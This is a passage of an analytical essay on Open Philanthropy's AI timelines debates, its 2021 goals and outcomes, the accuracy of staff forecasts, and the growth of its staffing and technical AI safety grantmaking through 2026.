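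In the same reply, Karnofsky called biological anchors the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, meaning the largest influence apart from his trust in other people's judgement. This is the strongest public evidence that Cotra's work shaped the views of Open Philanthropy's leadership, and it outweighs her caveat in the release note that the conclusions did not yet reflect an institutional view.

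In December 2025 Yudkowsky made the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had held timelines that were too long and underestimated the risk of catastrophe, and that these beliefs had controlled the funding. His two main examples were Cotra's 30-year median and a later report in which Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both were representative and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly such views.

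Yudkowsky asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had directed substantial sums, or that Open Philanthropy had promoted their views. He would not count internal debate, because an organisation can tolerate dissent and still ignore it. He also would not count a public concession that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, which he compared to an expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week.

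Several people disputed this account:

- **Grantmaking.** One respondent wrote that many staff believed the risk was above 10% and the median under 30 years. Many also thought that worlds with short timelines and high risk were easier to influence. By this respondent's estimate, most AI safety funding was therefore aimed at such worlds.
- **Karnofsky's view of risk.** In late 2022 Karnofsky had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Replying to Yudkowsky, he agreed with Oliver Habryka, another participant, that this range referred to a real catastrophe and described his view for most of the period. He added that his upper figure would now be nearer 50%.
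- **Oxford.** Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, described an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight researchers at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median dates for artificial general intelligence ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of these was 2034.
- **The use of Cotra's model.** Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasts of very rapid progress, recalled changing the inputs in her spreadsheet to the values he believed and getting a median of about 2030.

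Karnofsky's reply undermines the claim that Open Philanthropy's leadership thought catastrophe was less than 10% likely. Ord's exercise shows that Oxford researchers did not share a 30-year median, but those researchers did not control Open Philanthropy's grants. Kokotajlo's example supports both sides. It shows that people could use the model without accepting 2050, but Yudkowsky replied that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs, the answer comes from intuition.

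On public promotion, the evidence favours Yudkowsky somewhat more. A person who helped build Davidson's model of much faster progress said it was working by December 2021, but Davidson published it only after ChatGPT's release. The delay may reflect a year of checking and revision. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared drawing others into AI development. If that is right, outsiders could easily have mistaken the published forecasts for the whole range of opinion.

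Cotra wrote in her 2022 update, three years before the dispute, that shorter timelines should in theory shift money towards AI risk and away from other causes. In practice, she wrote, they made no difference to the amount, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI risk but lacked the capacity to find and evaluate enough grants. This counts against the idea that a 2050 median limited total spending on AI risk. The forecast may still have affected which projects received support, or how urgently the organisation tried to build that capacity. MIRI received its largest grant in 2020, so disagreement with the forecast did not rule out funding.

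Both sides rely heavily on recollection. Internal grant assessments from before November 2022 could settle much of the dispute if they record the timelines and risks investigators assumed. Rejected applications would be just as useful, since the grants Open Philanthropy made might not reveal a bias against urgent projects. Dated staff forecasts, committee votes and correspondence with applicants could show whose estimates influenced decisions when people disagreed.

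## How the plans compare with what happened later

Open Philanthropy met most of its goals for 2021, some of them easily. It clearly fell short on the model of near-termist spending that it had hoped to share. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, reported the results in May 2022 and again reprinted passages from the previous review. It left out the passage about sharing the model, just as Karnofsky had left out the 2020 target for the three AI reports.

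| Goal for 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Recommend over $200 million across six focus areas and GiveWell's top charities | Met: over $400 million |
| Keep giving in other areas relatively low | Probably met: no total given, but the organisation was winding down its US macroeconomic policy grants |
| Publish at least two more reports on transformative AI | Met, though one was a draft |
| Update the values that guide near-termist choices | Met, and published |
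| Share the near-termist spending model by about April 2022 | Not met |
| Launch multiple searches for programme officers by about April 2022 | Met: two officers hired and a third search under way |

GiveWell's recommendations account for the growth in grants. They received $300 million in 2021, up from $100 million in 2020, while everything else received roughly $100 million in both years. Berger (2021) explained in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* that GiveWell had found many more good opportunities and that Open Philanthropy expected to have more money to give away. He thought GiveWell would carry about $100 million over into 2022, but it carried over only about $20 million.

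In one of the two AI reports, Tom Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to rule out AI causing explosive growth this century. In a draft of the other, Joseph Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Yudkowsky later criticised that estimate, and Carlsmith later raised it to more than 10%.

Santosh Harish became the programme officer for South Asian air quality, and Norma Altshuler became the programme officer for global aid policy. The third search was for someone to support the effective altruism community's work on global health and wellbeing, and James Snowden later took that post.

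### The missing spending model

In July 2022 the model was still unpublished. In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) called it a very rough exercise and hoped to publish it within a year. They explained that if the staff could list every possible grant for the next 50 years, the staff would rank the grants by cost-effectiveness and fund them from the top until the money ran out. The last grant funded would set the minimum standard, or "bar", for all the others. Nobody can write such a list, so the model uses simulation instead.

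The model's main result was that Open Philanthropy should spend, each year, roughly 8–10% of the remaining assets meant for interventions like those GiveWell recommends. The next annual review, in May 2023, did not list the model among its research, and there is no clear sign that Open Philanthropy published it. Outsiders can therefore examine the reasoning and one of the results, but not the inputs.

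### How demanding the goals were

The grantmaking goal was as easy to meet as the one for 2020, and it was a poor forecast, since the actual figure was twice as high. The goal for AI reports was modest too. Carlsmith's draft came out in April 2021, the same month as the review, so it must have been nearly finished when Karnofsky promised two more reports.

A year later, Karnofsky and Berger set measurable targets. They aimed to double the 2021 total to about $800 million in 2022 and triple it to about $1.2 billion by 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in 2022. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger blamed the shortfall on a fall in the stock market and wrote that there was no longer a definite goal for 2024 or 2025. The organisation still came fairly close to the original 2025 target. It directed over $1 billion that year, including more than $200 million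 from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

### What became of impact evaluation

Karnofsky expected no significant progress on impact evaluation in 2021, and none of the next four annual reviews has a section on it. Staff did evaluate some programmes. By May 2022 they had reviewed the land use reform grants, judged the returns well above Open Philanthropy's bar and commissioned an outside check of their analysis. Karnofsky and Berger did not report a similar review of AI grants.

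The most informative public evidence about the staff's judgement is a study of their predictions. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff had experimented since early 2016 with assigning probabilities to events that mattered to their decisions. For example, an investigator recommending a grant could predict a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. The investigator would later mark the prediction true or false, usually when considering whether to renew the grant.

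Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions up to March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. He measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

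The staff's Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Prieto's figures show that their weakness was resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. A Brier score is roughly the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus resolution, plus calibration error. About half the events happened, so the uncertainty was 0.25. Resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. This small error means that events to which staff gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time.

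Prieto found clear overconfidence only in predictions above 90%. There were just eight of these, and slightly more than half came true. In a later reply to readers, Prieto accepted that there was weak evidence of overconfidence across the whole range.

The score is respectable for forecasts that mostly took seconds or minutes to make. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored about 0.21, though on different questions. But the investigators usually scored their own predictions, and 602 of those ready for scoring had not been judged true or false. Staff also partly controlled the outcomes of some predictions, such as whether they would want to renew a grant. Most of the examples Prieto gave concern hires, renewals and project milestones, which an investigator could predict perfectly without knowing whether a grant had made AI safer.

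### Staff growth and departures

Open Philanthropy had just over 40 staff in May 2020, according to Karnofsky. The 2021 review reported nine new hires, the next review reported 27 more, and the one after that reported 38. In May 2022, Karnofsky and Berger planned to hire more than 30 people that year and over 100 within four years, so hiring in the first year exceeded the plan. Staff numbers reached about 110 by March 2024 and nearly 150 by the end of that year.

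During this expansion, Karnofsky began a leave of absence on 8 March 2023 to explore working directly on AI safety, starting with standards that might prevent companies from deploying dangerous systems. Since 2018, he and the funders had been discussing how the organisation could run without him, and Berger's promotion to co-chief executive in 2021 was a step towards that. Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023, and Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024.

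Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, who wrote the three AI reports that Karnofsky had counted as complete, all left in 2025. Berger regretted losing them but thought it a good sign that other organisations could now employ people to do such work. He also saw a growing need for researchers who could turn big-picture work on AI into plans for grants, and he named rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for 2026.

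### The shortage of AI grantmakers

Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on global catastrophic risks, the portfolio that includes AI and biosecurity. Between 2019 and 2022, its annual grants in these areas grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled, so each staff member was responsible for at least three and a half times as much money on average. Berger thought the team had been too small to take all the opportunities that came with growing public concern about AI.

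The shortage was worst in technical AI safety. Cotra wrote on a public forum that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main focus was funding technical research projects, and that she had begun making grants in November 2022. Another forum participant pointed out that Daniel Dewey had earlier been a programme officer for AI risk for several years, but he had left by May 2021. Open Philanthropy may well have had nobody whose main job was funding this research for 18 months or more, beginning around the time of the 2021 review.

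Open Philanthropy kept making grants in that period. Karnofsky and Berger listed major 2021 grants to Redwood Research, which does technical safety research, and other staff, such as Asya Bergal, worked on AI grants. An organisation needs very few people to approve large grants to groups it already knows, but finding new groups and judging their research takes much more of a specialist's time.

### Too little money for technical safety in 2024

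The next admission was about money. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. He called this rate "too slow" and wrote that the organisation was now catching up. He gave two main reasons:

- **Hiring.** It had struggled to find qualified senior people. Cotra moved to other work in 2024, and a search for an experienced outsider to replace her failed. Peter Favaloro, who had helped build the near-termist spending model, took over late in the year.
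- **Past results.** Staff were disappointed with what earlier technical grants had achieved. Berger thought they had been slow to see that better AI systems were making such research more productive.

He also thought Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire for information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models. Staff had recognised its importance early, but in recent years nobody had clearly been in charge of it.

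An outsider had already noticed the low spending. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post based on the public grants database, counted $28 million in technical grants for 2024. Of that, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. All other technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

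The count is rough because the year was not yet over, Open Philanthropy often publishes grants late, and the analyst classified most of the grants by name alone. "Technical" also covered everything that was not policy, including some training programmes, so the fall since 2022 may partly reflect changes outside research. Berger's figures are higher but show a similar emphasis, with about $25 million, or half of the total, going to better benchmarks.

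The analyst worried that evaluations would reveal when dangerous AI systems had arrived but do nothing to stop them. Berger replied in effect that the tests were already useful, since the British and American governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of them to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. Both points can be true, but the value of a test depends on the decisions people base on it, and neither source gives an example of a result changing a decision.

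### Spending and staffing by 2026

Spending then rose very quickly. The 2025 letter gives figures only for technical safety research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published around September 2026, gives larger figures that also include security and efforts to bring people into the field.

| Year | Technical AI safety research | Technical safety, security and field-building |
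|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | not given | on track for over $1 billion |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in the broader category, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Grantmaking also became faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

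Faster approval leaves less time to find problems, and nobody can yet tell whether the new grants are as good as the old ones. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, but around September it still described staff time as the main limit on its impact.

### Was slow growth reasonable?

Emily Oehlsen and Otis Reid, two of the nine new staff in the 2021 review, joined as research fellows. Oehlsen is now president and oversees the work on catastrophic risks, and Reid leads global health and wellbeing. Their success supports the case for careful hiring, because a selective process found very capable people, but it is also a reason to have looked for more people like them sooner.

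Senior candidates were scarce. Few other funders had worked on catastrophic risks, so there was no large profession to recruit from, and by 2026 AI companies were offering some candidates millions of dollars a year. Berger also put some of the blame on the organisation, which he thought had given its staff too few chances to become leaders. He nearly missed the chance to rehire Howie Lempel, an early employee who went on to run the catastrophic risks work, and found out that Lempel was available only when a colleague told him.

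Disappointing results are a good reason to spend less, if the staff measured them well. When AI systems were weak, researchers could not test many of the failures they feared in advanced ones, so early grants plausibly achieved little. But Open Philanthropy has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders check this.

The fall in assets is a weaker excuse. Open Philanthropy's available money dropped by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell, and it paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023. But by Berger's reasoning, the drop should have affected global health more. Many global health grants are about equally cost-effective, so raising the funding bar slightly excludes many of them, while catastrophic risk grants tend to be far above or far below the bar.

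The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022 strengthened the case for spending on AI. Its founder's Future Fund had been a major donor in the same areas. Berger estimated that losing it cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Assuming that each 1% cut in funding makes the next dollar about 1% more valuable, he concluded that a dollar spent there would do more than twice as much good as before. By March 2024 the assets had recovered half of their losses, so those losses do little to explain low spending that year.

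The harm from delaying spending depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* compares the best spending schedule with a low constant rate. If the median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, the best schedule does between about 2% and 12% better, depending on how hard it is to achieve a good outcome. If the median date is 2030, it does between 12% and 39% better. Spending slowly would therefore have looked like a fairly small mistake on Cotra's 2020 forecast.

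### What Open Philanthropy could have known in 2021

In early 2021, Open Philanthropy could not have planned for the release of ChatGPT, the 2022 market crash or the rise and fall of the Future Fund. The sevenfold growth in grants was also still under way, so the mismatch between grants and staffing was not yet fully visible. Berger's criticism of the 2024 spending is based mostly on AI progress that came after the review.

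Karnofsky's own reviews had already shown that hiring was difficult. Given his views on AI timelines and on how large longtermist giving would eventually become, Open Philanthropy could expect to need many more specialists and years to find and train them. That was a good reason to start early even if AI turned out to be decades away. The leadership also knew who was making its technical AI grants and could see the gap when Dewey left.

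In the 2025 letter, Berger wrote that he had started each of the previous few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people with shorter timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had.
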